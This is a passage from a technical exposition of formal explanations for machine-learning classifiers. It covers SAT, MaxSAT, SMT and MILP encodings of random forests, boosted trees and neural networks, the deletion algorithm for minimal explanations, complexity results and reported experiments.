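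The clauses use one variable per threshold. Let L1 mean "petal length is below 2.45", and let L2, L3 and L4 mean that it is below 3, 4.75 and 4.85. Four free variables would allow 16 combinations, including absurd ones such as a length below 2.45 but not below 3. Three ordering clauses rule these out:

(not L1 or L2), (not L2 or L3), (not L3 or L4)

Only five combinations remain, one for each interval:

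| Interval variable | Petal length | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | below 2.45 | true | true | true | true |
| I2 | 2.45 to below 3 | false | true | true | true |
| I3 | 3 to below 4.75 | false | false | true | true |
| I4 | 4.75 to below 4.85 | false | false | false | true |
| I5 | 4.85 or more | false | false | false | false |

Further clauses tie each interval variable to its thresholds:

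- I1 means L1: (not I1 or L1), (I1 or not L1)
- I2 means "not L1 and L2": (not I2 or not L1), (not I2 or L2), (I2 or L1 or not L2)
- I3 means "not L2 and L3": (not I3 or not L2), (not I3 or L3), (I3 or L2 or not L3)
- I4 means "not L3 and L4": (not I4 or not L3), (not I4 or L4), (I4 or L3 or not L4)
- I5 means "not L4": (not I5 or not L4), (I5 or L4)

Izza and colleagues add the clause (I1 or I2 or I3 or I4 or I5), which already follows from the others. The encoding of petal length then has 17 clauses and nine variables. Sepal width and petal width need only one variable each, because one threshold separates their two intervals.

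The interval variables give each feature exactly one soft clause. For the flower above, the soft clauses are (I1), (not W) and (P), where W means "sepal width is below 2.95" and P means "petal width is below 1.7". Dropping (I1) lets petal length take any value. With threshold variables, fixing a petal length of 3.5 would take two literals, "not L2" and "L3", and the solver would have to drop both at once to free the feature. Sepal length has no variable, so it cannot appear in an explanation of this model.

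Other features are simpler to encode. A yes-or-no feature is already a Boolean variable, and a categorical feature gets one variable per category, exactly one of which is true. The only likely mistake is to put a value that falls exactly on a threshold in the wrong interval. XGBoost, which trained the Iris model, tests whether a value is "less than" the threshold, but scikit-learn tests "less than or equal to", so in scikit-learn trees each threshold belongs to the interval below it.

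### One variable per path

Each path gets a variable that is true exactly when all the path's conditions hold. T1 has two paths, R1 for petal lengths below 2.45 and R2 for the rest, and their clauses are:

(not R1 or L1), (R1 or not L1), (not R2 or not L1), (R2 or L1)

Two more clauses state that the flower follows exactly one path in T1:

(R1 or R2), (not R1 or not R2)

A path with several conditions works the same way. If R7 stands for "sepal width ≥ 2.95 and petal length < 3", its clauses are (not R7 or not W), (not R7 or L2) and (R7 or W or not L2). A path with d conditions needs d clauses of two literals and one clause of d + 1 literals.

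Trees that share a path can share its variable. T4 makes the same test as T1, so it reuses R1 and R2. The total for setosa is then 0.72284 if R1 is true and −0.41527 if R2 is true. The six Iris trees have 18 leaves but only 11 different paths, one for each row of the table of scores. Izza and colleagues report that boosted-tree models often contain repeated paths.

The number of clauses grows in proportion to the size of the trees, which can double with each additional level. A full tree has 8 leaves at depth 3 and 256 at depth 8. Izza and colleagues recommend the method for depths up to 6 and expect it to become intractable between depths 8 and 10, whichever solver is used. The lower end of that range looks pessimistic, because Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, had already explained a forest of 100 trees of depth 8, trained to recognise the 26 letters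 of the alphabet. Its encoding had 68,148 clauses, and an explanation took 1.61 seconds on average and 6.91 seconds at worst.

### Counting votes

In a random forest with majority voting, each tree needs one variable per class, such as "tree 7 votes for setosa". For each path, a clause requires the tree to vote for the class at the leaf if all the path's conditions hold. This clause makes the right vote true but does not stop the solver from making other votes true as well, so the encoding also requires each tree to vote for exactly one class.

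We can write the toy loan classifier as a forest of three trees. One approves if x1 is 1, another approves if x2 and x3 are both 1, and the last always approves. An applicant needs two approvals out of three, so one from either of the first two trees is enough, which gives the formula x1 or (x2 and x3). To look for a counterexample to an approval, the hard clauses must require at least two refusals. If r1, r2 and r3 are the refusal votes, this means that every pair contains a refusal:

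(r1 or r2), (r1 or r3), (r2 or r3)

Since r3 is always false, r1 and r2 must both be true. The vote r1 means "not x1", and r2 means "not x2 or not x3". These are the two hard clauses the toy classifier had before.

"At least two of three" is a *cardinality constraint*, a limit on how many variables in a list are true. Spelling one out as above works for three trees but not for a hundred, because "at least 51 of 100" would need a clause for every group of 50 trees, or about 10²⁹ clauses. Ji and Darwiche point out that any CNF encoding of a majority without auxiliary variables has exponential size.

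Auxiliary variables keep the encoding small. The sorting network that Ji and Darwiche use to build circuits also works here if every intermediate result gets its own variable. Each comparator then takes six clauses, three to define "a or b" and three to define "a and b". A standard network for 128 inputs, enough for 100 trees, has 1,471 comparators. One more clause completes the constraint by requiring output 51 to be true. Izza and Marques-Silva use a related construction called a cardinality network.

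If the auxiliary variables take the wrong values, the formula is false even for an input that belongs to the class. The sufficiency test still works, because a solver searching for a counterexample can assign these variables the right values.

### Ties and rival classes

A forest of 100 trees can split 50 to 50, so the encoding needs a rule for ties. Izza and Marques-Silva put the classes in a fixed order and give a tie to the earlier one. With two classes and n trees, the number of votes that a counterexample needs then depends on which class the forest predicted:

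- If it predicted the earlier class, the later class needs more than half the votes, which is n/2 rounded down, plus 1. With 100 trees, that is 51.
- If it predicted the later class, the earlier class needs at least half, which is n/2 rounded up. With 100 trees, that is 50.

Izza and colleagues give the bound for the earlier class as n/2 rounded down. Rounding down makes no difference with 100 trees, but with three trees a class could win with a single vote.

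With more than two classes, a rival can win without a majority, so the encoding has to compare two counts. Suppose the forest predicted class j and we ask whether class k could win. The number of votes for j equals n minus the number of trees that do not vote for j. Class k therefore gets at least as many votes as j exactly when

(votes for k) + (trees that do not vote for j) ≥ n

This is again a cardinality constraint. If k comes later in the order, a tie is not enough, so the bound rises to n + 1. The 26 letters would require 25 such constraints, one per rival. Izza and Marques-Silva reduce these to two, one for rivals earlier in the order and one for later ones, by adding variables that the solver sets to select the rival to test.

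The vote constraint must require a class other than the predicted one to win, which is easy to get wrong. In an example from Izza and colleagues, a three-tree Iris forest predicts setosa, but the constraint requires at least two votes for setosa. The instance satisfies that constraint, so a solver would report that even the set of all features is not sufficient. The constraint should require two votes for versicolor or two for virginica.

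The same three trees show how much the voting rule can matter. An encoding with the wrong rule gives correct explanations of a slightly different model. Consider a flower with sepal length 5.4, sepal width 3.0, petal length 5.0 and petal width 1.5. One tree votes for each species, so the tie rule picks the first class, setosa. Scikit-learn's random forests instead average the class probabilities stored at the leaves. For this flower, the probabilities from the three trees add up to 1.00 for setosa, 1.07 for versicolor and 0.93 for virginica, so the answer is versicolor. Ji and Darwiche's treatment of ties would place the flower in all three classes.

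### How fast the solver is on real forests

No method is likely to be fast on every forest, because Izza and Marques-Silva proved that explaining forests is at least as hard as finding prime implicants of an "or" of conjunctions, a known hard problem. Their proof turns any such formula into a forest using the construction shown above for the loan classifier. It makes one tree for each conjunction and adds trees that always vote yes, one fewer than there are conjunctions. Deciding whether a set of features is an abductive explanation of a forest is complete for the class Dᴾ, whose problems each combine an NP question with the opposite of one. Here the NP question is whether dropping any single feature allows a counterexample, and the other question is whether the full set allows none.

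Forests trained in practice are much easier than the worst case. Izza and colleagues report results for 31 datasets, with 100 trees per forest, on a dual-core laptop with 8 GB of memory. The table gives a selection, with averages per instance in the last two columns.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Tree depth | Variables | Clauses | Features in explanation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
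| iris | 4 | 3 | 6 | 16,346 | 25,603 | 2.0 | 0.03 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 3 | 4 | 17,854 | 29,230 | 2.1 | 0.13 |
| biodegradation | 41 | 2 | 5 | 11,007 | 23,842 | 16.8 | 0.29 |
| sonar | 60 | 2 | 5 | 9,938 | 20,537 | 36.0 | 0.09 |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 6 | 44,523 | 88,696 | 8.1 | 1.15 |
| karhunen | 64 | 10 | 5 | 36,708 | 70,224 | 35.2 | 2.78 |

The average time per explanation was under one second for every dataset except vowel and karhunen. Both have many classes, which seems to matter more than the number of features. Sonar has 60 features but only two classes, and an explanation took less than a tenth of a second. The number of classes also affects the size of the encoding. A two-class forest for an appendicitis dataset has more tree nodes than the iris forest but needs only 5,181 variables, so comparing vote counts probably takes up most of the iris encoding.

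For several of these datasets, the main problem is now the length of the explanations rather than the time needed to compute them. An explanation for the sonar data takes 0.09 seconds to compute, but it includes 36 of the 60 readings, and few people would get much out of it. The ann-thyroid explanations are far more useful because they include only about two of the 21 features.

In the 2021 experiments, the solver was also faster than Anchor on 8,438 of 8,746 instances, and Anchor took about 14 times as long on average. This comparison covers only running time, but it shows that a proof need not take longer than sampling, at least for forests of this size. Izza and Marques-Silva had to modify scikit-learn to get majority voting, so the timings do not apply directly to its standard forests.

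Once a forest is encoded as clauses, a solver can also check properties of the whole model. Izza and colleagues test *individual fairness*, the condition that two people who differ only in protected attributes such as race or gender always get the same prediction. Equivalently, the unprotected features must be a sufficient set for every instance. The test puts two copies of the forest into one formula, gives both the same unprotected features and requires their predictions to differ. It took less than half a second per model, including the encoding. A forest trained on German credit data passed, but those trained on data about income, reoffending and public-sector employment failed, even though the employment model had 100% accuracy on test data. The pair of people that makes a model fail may be unrealistic, because the solver can choose any combination of feature values.

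### Weighted votes

Boosted trees replace the vote count with a sum of real numbers, so a solver must check whether any rival class's total can overtake the predicted class's. Boolean logic can express this as a *pseudo-Boolean constraint*, a cardinality constraint in which each variable has a weight. Fifty equal votes can produce only 51 different counts, but fifty trees with eight leaves each can produce up to 8⁵⁰ different totals, and an encoding that tracks partial sums may need variables for a large share of them. A binary adder, like the circuits that add numbers in a processor, is much smaller, but a solver can deduce little from it until most of the inputs are fixed.

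*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) avoids the translation by combining a SAT solver with procedures for other kinds of constraints, such as linear equations over real numbers. The SAT solver assigns truth values, and the arithmetic procedure checks whether the resulting equations and inequalities have a solution. If not, the procedure returns the conflict as a new clause and the search continues.

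In the encoding of the Iris model, a real variable represents each tree's score. T1 becomes "if L1 then r1 = 0.42762" and "if not L1 then r1 = −0.21853", and the setosa total is v1 = r1 + r4. The other trees are encoded the same way, and v2 and v3 are the totals for the other two classes. A counterexample to "setosa" is an assignment in which v2 or v3 exceeds v1.

To test whether sepal length, sepal width and petal width are sufficient to determine the predicted class of the flower above, the solver fixes these three and searches for a petal length that changes the class. At a petal length of 2.5, setosa gets −0.41527, versicolor −0.40355 and virginica −0.41645, so versicolor wins by 0.01172. The three features are therefore not sufficient, and every explanation of this flower's classification must include petal length.

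Small differences between totals can also make an explanation surprising. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) describes a boosted model that sorts zoo animals into seven classes using one tree per class, each of which tests a single feature. The reptile tree tests only whether the animal is venomous. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, but one explanation for this prediction omits venom and lists six other values: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. These values keep the total for every other class at about −0.054 or lower. The reptile total is about −0.044 even for an animal without venom, so the model still predicts "reptile".

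SMT works for weighted forests and boosted trees of practical size, but it can be slow. The hardest boosted-tree instance in the experiments of Izza and colleagues took almost 25 minutes. They get better times with MaxSAT, using the difference between two totals as the objective. A majority-vote forest is a special case of a boosted model, with a copy of each tree for every class and scores of 0 and 1. It is still worth encoding separately, because counting is much easier for a SAT solver than adding arbitrary weights.

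### Neurons

In a *binarized* neural network, the weights and the values passed between neurons are all +1 or −1. A neuron with n inputs multiplies each input by its weight, adds a constant b called the bias, and outputs +1 if the result is at least 0. Each product is +1 if the input has the same sign as its weight and −1 otherwise. If m inputs match their weights, the products add up to m − (n − m) = 2m − n. The neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when

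m ≥ (n − b) / 2

This is a cardinality constraint, just like a majority vote. Take three inputs with weights +1, +1 and −1 and a bias of 0. Write x1, x2 and x3 for "the input is +1" and y for "the output is +1". At least 1.5 inputs must match, which means two, so y is true when at least two of "x1", "x2" and "not x3" are true. Six clauses express this:

(not y or x1 or x2), (not y or x1 or not x3), (not y or x2 or not x3)

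(y or not x1 or not x2), (y or not x1 or x3), (y or not x2 or x3)

The first line allows the output to be +1 only if at least two inputs match, and the second forces it to be +1 if they do. The encoding needs both because the output feeds into later neurons, whose weights may have either sign. Encodings of larger neurons use the same sorting or cardinality networks as those of forests.

Most neural networks have real-valued weights and signals. A common type of neuron is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The interval method does not work for these networks because a ReLU neuron combines all its inputs, whereas a tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number. The boundary between classes can therefore run diagonally through any box.

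Ignatiev and colleagues instead use *mixed-integer linear programming*, or MILP, in which a solver handles linear constraints over real variables and whole-number variables together. For a neuron with inputs x, weights a and bias b, the encoding adds the output y, a second real variable s and a switch z that is 0 or 1:

- a·x + b = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- if z = 1, then y ≤ 0
- if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

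The variable y holds the positive part of the sum, s holds the size of the negative part, and the switch z forces one of them to be zero. In the paper's example, one neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 and another computes x₁ + x₂ + 1. For the input (1, 3), the sums are −2 and 5, so the first neuron gets z = 1, y = 0 and s = 2, and the second gets z = 0, y = 5 and s = 0. Without the switch, y = 3 and s = 5 would also satisfy y − s = −2, so the solver could return outputs that the network never produces.

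Once every switch has a value, the whole network is a linear function, so the hard part is searching through the combinations of switch values. Twenty neurons can have up to about a million combinations. The encoding can leave out the final step that turns the network's outputs into probabilities, because that step does not change which output is largest.

An SMT solver can handle the same constraints. Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that MILP consistently did better, and its average time per explanation was lower on 10 of their 12 tabular datasets. The gap was much wider on images. For networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons that told two handwritten digits apart, the MILP solver took about 53 seconds per explanation on average, while none of the SMT solvers they tried produced one within an hour. The explanations contained 64% of the 784 pixels on average. For tree ensembles the ranking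 is reversed. Izza and colleagues dropped MILP from their comparison because an SMT solver was much faster, which they attribute to the large number of Boolean variables in tree encodings.

By 2020, according to Ignatiev, abductive reasoning could handle boosted trees of practical size but only neural networks "of modest size". Faster programs for verifying neural networks already existed in 2018, but Ignatiev and colleagues did not test them because computing an explanation takes many related queries, and the solver has to add and remove constraints efficiently between them. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) lists five papers from 2023 and 2024 on formal explanations for large-scale models.

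## Extracting one minimal explanation

A program that can run the sufficiency test can find an abductive explanation by deletion. It starts with every feature fixed at its value in the instance and tries to free the features one at a time. Ignatiev and colleagues used this algorithm to explain neural networks. For an instance v with class c, the steps are:

1. Let X be the set of all features.
2. Take a feature i that has not had its turn.
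3. Ask the solver for an input that agrees with v on every feature in X except i and gets a class other than c.
4. If the solver proves that no such input exists, remove i from X. If it finds one, leave i in X.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every feature has had its turn, then return X.

Step 3 tests whether X without i is sufficient. Only this step uses the model, so the loop is the same for a SAT, SMT or MILP solver. The loop also works with a decision diagram, where each test takes linear time. The method for monotonic classifiers described earlier uses the same loop but replaces each solver call with two runs of the model.

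### Why one pass is enough

The algorithm never retests a feature it has kept, because removing other features from X later cannot make that feature redundant. This follows solely from the fact that a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added.

X is always sufficient, because it starts as the full set and loses a feature only when the smaller set passes the test. Let i be any feature in the final set, and let Xᵢ be the set when i was tested. Since i was kept, the solver found a counterexample that agrees with v on every feature in Xᵢ other than i. The algorithm never adds features, so the final set is contained in Xᵢ, and the same counterexample agrees with v on every feature in the final set other than i. Removing any feature i therefore makes the final set insufficient, so the final set is minimal.

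With n features, the loop makes exactly n tests, regardless of the explanation's length. For 20 features, it makes 20 tests, while testing every subset would take more than a million.

For the approved applicant (1,1,1) and the toy classifier x1 or (x2 and x3), two runs in opposite orders look like this:

| Order | Feature on trial | Features still fixed | Counterexample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
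| x1, x2, x3 | x1 | x2, x3 | none | x1 goes |
| | x2 | x3 | 001 | x2 stays |
| | x3 | x2 | 010 | x3 stays |
| x3, x2, x1 | x3 | x1, x2 | none | x3 goes |
| | x2 | x1 | none | x2 goes |
| | x1 | none | 000 | x1 stays |

The first run returns {x2, x3} and the second returns {x1}. Both are correct abductive explanations of the same decision.

### The order of the features selects the explanation

Of the six possible orders for the toy classifier, the two that start with x1 give {x2, x3} and the other four give {x1}. The first feature tested is kept only if it belongs to every abductive explanation, because otherwise the remaining features are sufficient without it. Features near the end of the order are more likely to be kept, since fewer others remain fixed by then. Any abductive explanation can be obtained by testing all the features outside it first. Each of those features is dropped because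 the explanation itself is still fixed, and then none of the explanation's own features can be dropped.

The order therefore ranks the features by preference, with the least wanted first. A bank that wants to know whether a decision can be explained without the applicant's age should test age first. If that single solver call shows that age cannot be dropped, every explanation of the decision includes it.

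For the Iris flower and the boosted-tree model described earlier, the order makes no difference. If the program tries to drop sepal length, sepal width, petal length and petal width in turn, it drops sepal length because no tree tests it. It also drops sepal width, because with petal length fixed at 1.4, setosa scores 0.72284 and virginica −0.41645, while versicolor can reach at most 0.36131 + 0.27994 = 0.64125, so setosa still wins. It keeps petal length, because a length of 2.5 makes versicolor win, and drops petal width for the same reason as sepal width. Only petal length remains, and since every explanation must include it, there is no other abductive explanation.

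Image classifiers have far more possible explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues explained a network that distinguished handwritten 1s from 3s, testing the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right. The explanations consisted mostly of pixels in the lower part of the image. Those pixels were tested last, so their prevalence reflects the testing order at least as much as what the network relies on. Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge that such an explanation is logically correct but gives a user no reasonable hint about why the network chose that digit.

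Two other orders gave explanations that were easier to relate to the digit. One tested the pixels far from the center first, and the other tested the dark background pixels before the light strokes. Even then, no explanation of the "one" followed its shape exactly. Some threes cover the whole area of a one, so some background pixels have to stay dark to rule out a three.

Rough importance scores from a sampling method can also set the order, with the least important features first. Poor scores may lead to a longer or less helpful explanation, but the result is still sufficient and minimal. No simple ranking guarantees the shortest explanation, and finding it requires a different algorithm that needs more computation.

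### The link to minimal unsatisfiable subsets

SAT researchers studied the same extraction problem long before anyone applied it to classifiers. They call a minimal unsatisfiable core a *minimal unsatisfiable subset*, or MUS. Each abductive explanation is an MUS of the soft clauses that fix the features.

In these terms, the first run in the table starts by dropping the soft clause (x1), and the formula stays unsatisfiable. If (x2) is dropped as well, the assignment 001 satisfies all the remaining clauses, so (x2) must be kept.

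Izza and colleagues note that, because of this match, any off-the-shelf program for extracting an MUS can compute an abductive explanation. These programs require only a yes-or-no property that, once true of a set, stays true when elements are added.

The same idea gives one contrastive explanation. The program starts with every feature free to vary and fixes them one at a time at their original values. If the prediction can still change, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise, the program frees it. For the approved applicant, fixing x1 alone forces approval, so the program frees x1. Fixing x2 still allows the refused applicant 010, so x2 stays fixed. Fixing x3 as well would force approval, so the program frees x3. The features left free, {x1, x3}, are one of the two contrastive explanations found earlier.

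### Using fewer tests

The deletion algorithm tests each feature once, even if the explanation has only three features out of hundreds. Other algorithms remove whole groups of features with a single test, so they need fewer tests when the explanation is short.

*Dichotomic search* lists the features and uses binary search to find the shortest initial stretch that is sufficient. It discards the features after that stretch and permanently fixes the last feature in it, because the stretch is not sufficient without that feature. It then repeats the search on the earlier features, stopping when the permanently fixed features are sufficient on their own. The result is the same explanation that deletion would find by going through the list from the end.

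*QuickXplain* (Junker, 2004) splits the features into two halves. It keeps the first half fixed and finds which features of the second half are still needed. It then fixes only those and finds which features of the first half are needed. Each step splits its half again in the same way. If the features already fixed are sufficient, the algorithm discards a whole half after one test.

The *progression* algorithm, from 2013, tries to remove 1 feature, then 2, then 4, doubling the group after each success. When a removal fails, a binary search within the group finds the feature responsible. The algorithm keeps that feature and starts again with small groups. The number of tests grows at about the same rate as in QuickXplain.

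The table compares the number of tests for an image of 784 pixels. Here n is the number of features, and k is the number of features in the explanation.

| Method | Tests in general | 3 pixels in the explanation | 501 pixels in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| deletion | n | 784 | 784 |
| dichotomic search | up to about log₂ n for each feature kept | at most 40 | about 4,000 |
| QuickXplain | at most about 2k × log₂(n/k) + 2k | at most about 54 | 1,000 to 1,650 |

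The last column is the realistic one for the handwritten digits, because 501 pixels is 64% of the image, the average explanation size that Ignatiev and colleagues found. QuickXplain always makes at least 2(k − 1) tests, so it needs more tests than plain deletion when the explanation contains much more than half the features. For the sonar forest described earlier, where an average explanation contains 36 of 60 readings, it would need at least 70 tests instead of 60. Izza and colleagues use plain deletion for tree ensembles and say that QuickXplain and progression may reduce the number of calls "in some cases".

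The proofs that solvers produce can also reduce the number of tests. When a SAT solver finds that a formula has no solution, it can usually report which of the fixed values its proof used. These values form an unsatisfiable core, and every feature outside the core can be dropped at once. A program can therefore make one call with all features fixed, then run deletion on only the core. Each later test that passes gives another core, which may remove further features. This adds only one call to plain deletion, so it is worth trying even when the explanation may be long.

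The core is not always minimal, so the deletion loop is still necessary. Starting from a core also gives the user some loss of control over which explanation is returned. In the toy case, a user who wants an explanation without x1 puts it first in the deletion order and, if no core is used, gets {x2, x3}. If the solver's first core is {x1}, the result is {x1} whatever the order. A user who cares about the order should ignore the cores or accept only those that respect it.

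The number of tests is also an imperfect measure of running time. A test that fixes few features leaves the solver more inputs to search, so an algorithm that makes fewer but harder tests may take longer.

### Stopping before the end

Because X is sufficient at every step, a user can stop the loop at any time and still have a correct rule, though it may contain redundant conditions. If the second run in the table stops after one test, it returns {x1, x2}. Collateral and a steady income guarantee approval, but the income is redundant. Only untested features could still be redundant, because any feature kept after a test is necessary within the current set.

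Similarly, if the solver reaches a time limit on an individual test, the program should keep the feature, even though it may be redundant. It must never treat a timeout as proof that no counterexample exists, because the resulting set might not be sufficient.

The deletion loop can also start from a subset of the features. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that a program can test an explanation from a heuristic method and then reduce it further. If the explanation is sufficient, the loop only has to try deleting the features in it.

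### How hard the problem is

Each test can take a very long time in the worst case. Deciding whether a given set of features is an abductive explanation of a majority-vote forest is Dᴾ-complete, which means that the problem belongs to the class Dᴾ and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

Deciding whether a set of features is a minimal explanation of a random forest's prediction is in Dᴾ because it combines an NP question, whether the set is minimal, with a coNP question, whether it is sufficient. One counterexample for each feature, showing that the set is no longer sufficient without it, proves minimality, and we can check each one by running the forest. A single counterexample also refutes sufficiency, but no similarly short list of inputs is known to prove it.

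For the other part, Izza and colleagues use the construction described earlier, which turns an "or" of n conjunctions into a forest of 2n − 1 trees, n − 1 of which always vote yes. If at least one conjunction is true, at least n trees vote yes and win. If none is true, the n − 1 yes votes lose to n no votes. The forest therefore computes the original formula, and checking an explanation of the forest is the same as checking a prime implicant of the formula, which was already known to be Dᴾ-complete. The result carries over to boosted trees and weighted forests because both can represent majority voting. Izza and colleagues also state it for contrastive explanations.

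Checking a set of k features takes only k + 1 tests, and a program can merge the k tests for minimality into a single query by putting k copies of the forest into one formula. The number of queries is therefore small, but each one can be hard in the worst case.

The result rules out a method that is fast on every forest only if P and NP are different, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no polynomial-time algorithm. Whether they differ was still an open problem in late November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that they do at 96%, after Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported speculation about unpublished results but treated P versus NP as unsolved.

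In October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation of a stronger assumption, the *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH), and Anthropic followed with its own. ETH stated that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for clauses of three literals, needs time 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm replaces the exponent cn with one proportional to n × log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly slower than n. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

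The refutation doesn't speed up any explanation. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The largest forest encoding in the earlier table has 44,523 variables. But we can no longer cite ETH as a reason why sufficiency tests must take exponential time in the worst case. The weaker claim, that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, still stands.

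Vidal and Ferry (2026) stress in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that an NP-hard problem can still be tractable in practice. For example, most explanations for the forests of 100 trees described earlier took less than a second to compute.

### The first experiments

The deletion algorithm's first tests on neural networks, published in 2019, were much smaller than what is possible now. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons on 12 tabular datasets, reaching at least 92% accuracy on each. They gave the program 30 minutes on a laptop to explain all the instances in each dataset. They compared CPLEX, a MILP solver, with Yices2, the fastest of the SMT solvers they tried. The table shows six of the datasets.

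| Dataset | Features | Features in explanation: least, average, most | SMT seconds: average, slowest | MILP seconds: average, slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 3, 4.56, 11 | 0.04, 0.10 | 0.13, 0.37 |
| spect | 22 | 3, 7.31, 20 | 0.13, 0.88 | 0.07, 0.29 |
| australian | 14 | 1, 8.79, 14 | 1.38, 17.00 | 0.33, 1.43 |
| cleve | 13 | 4, 8.62, 13 | 3.32, 60.74 | 0.32, 0.60 |
| cleveland | 13 | 7, 9.23, 13 | not finished | 0.34, 1.02 |
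| backache | 32 | 13, 19.28, 26 | 5.08, 22.21 | 0.85, 2.75 |

The MILP solver's advantage came from the hard instances. On each of the 11 datasets that the SMT solver finished, its quickest explanation took no longer than the MILP solver's. But its slowest explanation took longer than the MILP solver's on ten of them, and about 100 times as long on cleve. The MILP solver never took more than three seconds to find an explanation for tabular data.

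The explanation lengths are less encouraging. The average explanation contained between 29% and 87% of the features, depending on the dataset, with a mean of about 60%. The paper describes this as a reasonable reduction, but on nine of the 12 datasets, at least one instance's explanation included every feature. For those instances, the full set is the only sufficient one, so no other order could have given a shorter explanation.

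Each explanation of a digit image took 53 seconds on average and required 784 tests, or about 0.07 seconds per test. The explanations contained between 46% and 80% of the pixels on average, depending on the pair of digits and the network. The running time would be lower today. Vidal and Ferry report that better algorithms and hardware have together made MILP solvers a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, although part of that gain came before 2018. A faster solver would still return the same explanations for the same networks and feature orders, so they would be just as large.

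## Using MaxSAT to test whether features are sufficient

The deletion loop works with any solver, so a faster sufficiency test speeds up every explanation. For boosted trees, the slow part of the test is comparing the classes' totals, each the sum of dozens of leaf scores with many decimals. In *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues (2022) make this comparison the objective of a MaxSAT problem instead of encoding it in the clauses.

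The hard clauses describe the trees, as before, and fix the features in X at their values in the instance. No clause requires a rival to win. Instead, the solver takes one rival class at a time and looks for the input that gives it the largest lead:

maximize (rival's total) − (predicted class's total)

If the largest lead is negative, this rival cannot tie with or beat the predicted class on any input that agrees with the instance on X. If it is zero or more, the solver's best assignment describes an input on which the predicted class does not beat this rival. A third class may win on that input, but the test only has to show that the prediction can change. A lead of exactly zero also counts as a counterexample, although some models would break the tie in favour of the predicted class. Explanations can therefore be longer than necessary, but they are still sufficient.

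Testing X in a model with K classes takes K − 1 of these problems, one for each rival class, and X is sufficient exactly when the largest lead is negative for every rival. For example, the Iris model from earlier classifies a flower with sepal width 2.5, petal length 3.5 and petal width 1.0 as versicolor. If only petal length may vary, virginica's largest lead is −0.08552, but setosa's is 0.08159, which occurs at any petal length below 2.45, so the other features are not sufficient.

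Negative leads for all rivals show that X is sufficient, but not that it is minimal. The deletion loop takes care of that.

### Turning leaf scores into soft clauses

The weights of soft clauses are positive, but many leaf scores are negative, and subtracting the predicted class's total reverses the signs of its scores. A simple identity solves this. If R counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, then "not R" equals 1 − R, so

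−w × R = w × (not R) − w

A negative coefficient on R becomes a positive weight on "not R", plus a constant that the program adds back at the end.

The comparison of virginica with setosa in the Iris model involves five paths. Numbering the paths by their rows in the earlier table of scores, and adding up the scores of trees that share a path, gives these totals:

- setosa: 0.72284 × R1 − 0.41527 × R2
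- virginica: −0.41645 × R9 + 0.16249 × R10 + 0.72452 × R11

Virginica's lead is the second line minus the first, which gives five soft clauses:

| Path | Conditions | Coefficient in the lead | Soft clause | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | petal length < 2.45 | −0.72284 | not R1 | 0.72284 |
| R2 | petal length ≥ 2.45 | 0.41527 | R2 | 0.41527 |
| R9 | petal length < 4.75 | −0.41645 | not R9 | 0.41645 |
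| R10 | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width < 1.7 | 0.16249 | R10 | 0.16249 |
| R11 | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width ≥ 1.7 | 0.72452 | R11 | 0.72452 |

The two negative coefficients leave a constant of −1.13929, so the lead equals the total weight of the satisfied clauses minus 1.13929. If an input could satisfy all five clauses, virginica would lead by 1.30228, which is the sum of the three positive coefficients. Each violated clause reduces the lead by its weight. Calling the total weight of the violated clauses the cost, we get

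lead = 1.30228 − cost

Maximizing the lead is therefore the same as minimizing the cost. For versicolor, the upper bound is 1.05652 instead of 1.30228. The table gives the results for the flower with sepal length 5.1, sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2, which the model classifies as setosa.

| Fixed features | Rival | Ceiling | Lowest cost | Largest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
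| petal length only | versicolor | 1.05652 | 1.13811 | −0.08159 |
| petal length only | virginica | 1.30228 | 2.44157 | −1.13929 |
| all except petal length | versicolor | 1.05652 | 0.70784 | 0.34868 |
| all except petal length | virginica | 1.30228 | 0.72452 | 0.57776 |

With petal length fixed, both leads are negative, so petal length is sufficient by itself. With petal length free and the other features fixed, a flower with a petal length of 5 satisfies every soft clause for virginica except R11, and virginica leads by 0.57776.

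The same method works for the random forests that scikit-learn trains by default, which average class probabilities instead of counting votes. Izza and colleagues first documented this extension in a 2025 report. A leaf's coefficient in the rival's lead is then its probability for the rival class minus its probability for the predicted class. One leaf of their three-tree Iris forest gives versicolor a probability of 0.843 and setosa 0.093. If the forest predicted setosa and versicolor is the rival, reaching that leaf adds 0.750 to versicolor's lead.

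### How a core-guided solver finds the optimum

Ignatiev and colleagues use RC2, a *core-guided* MaxSAT solver. It begins by treating all the soft clauses as if they were hard, then relaxes them only as far as the contradictions require:

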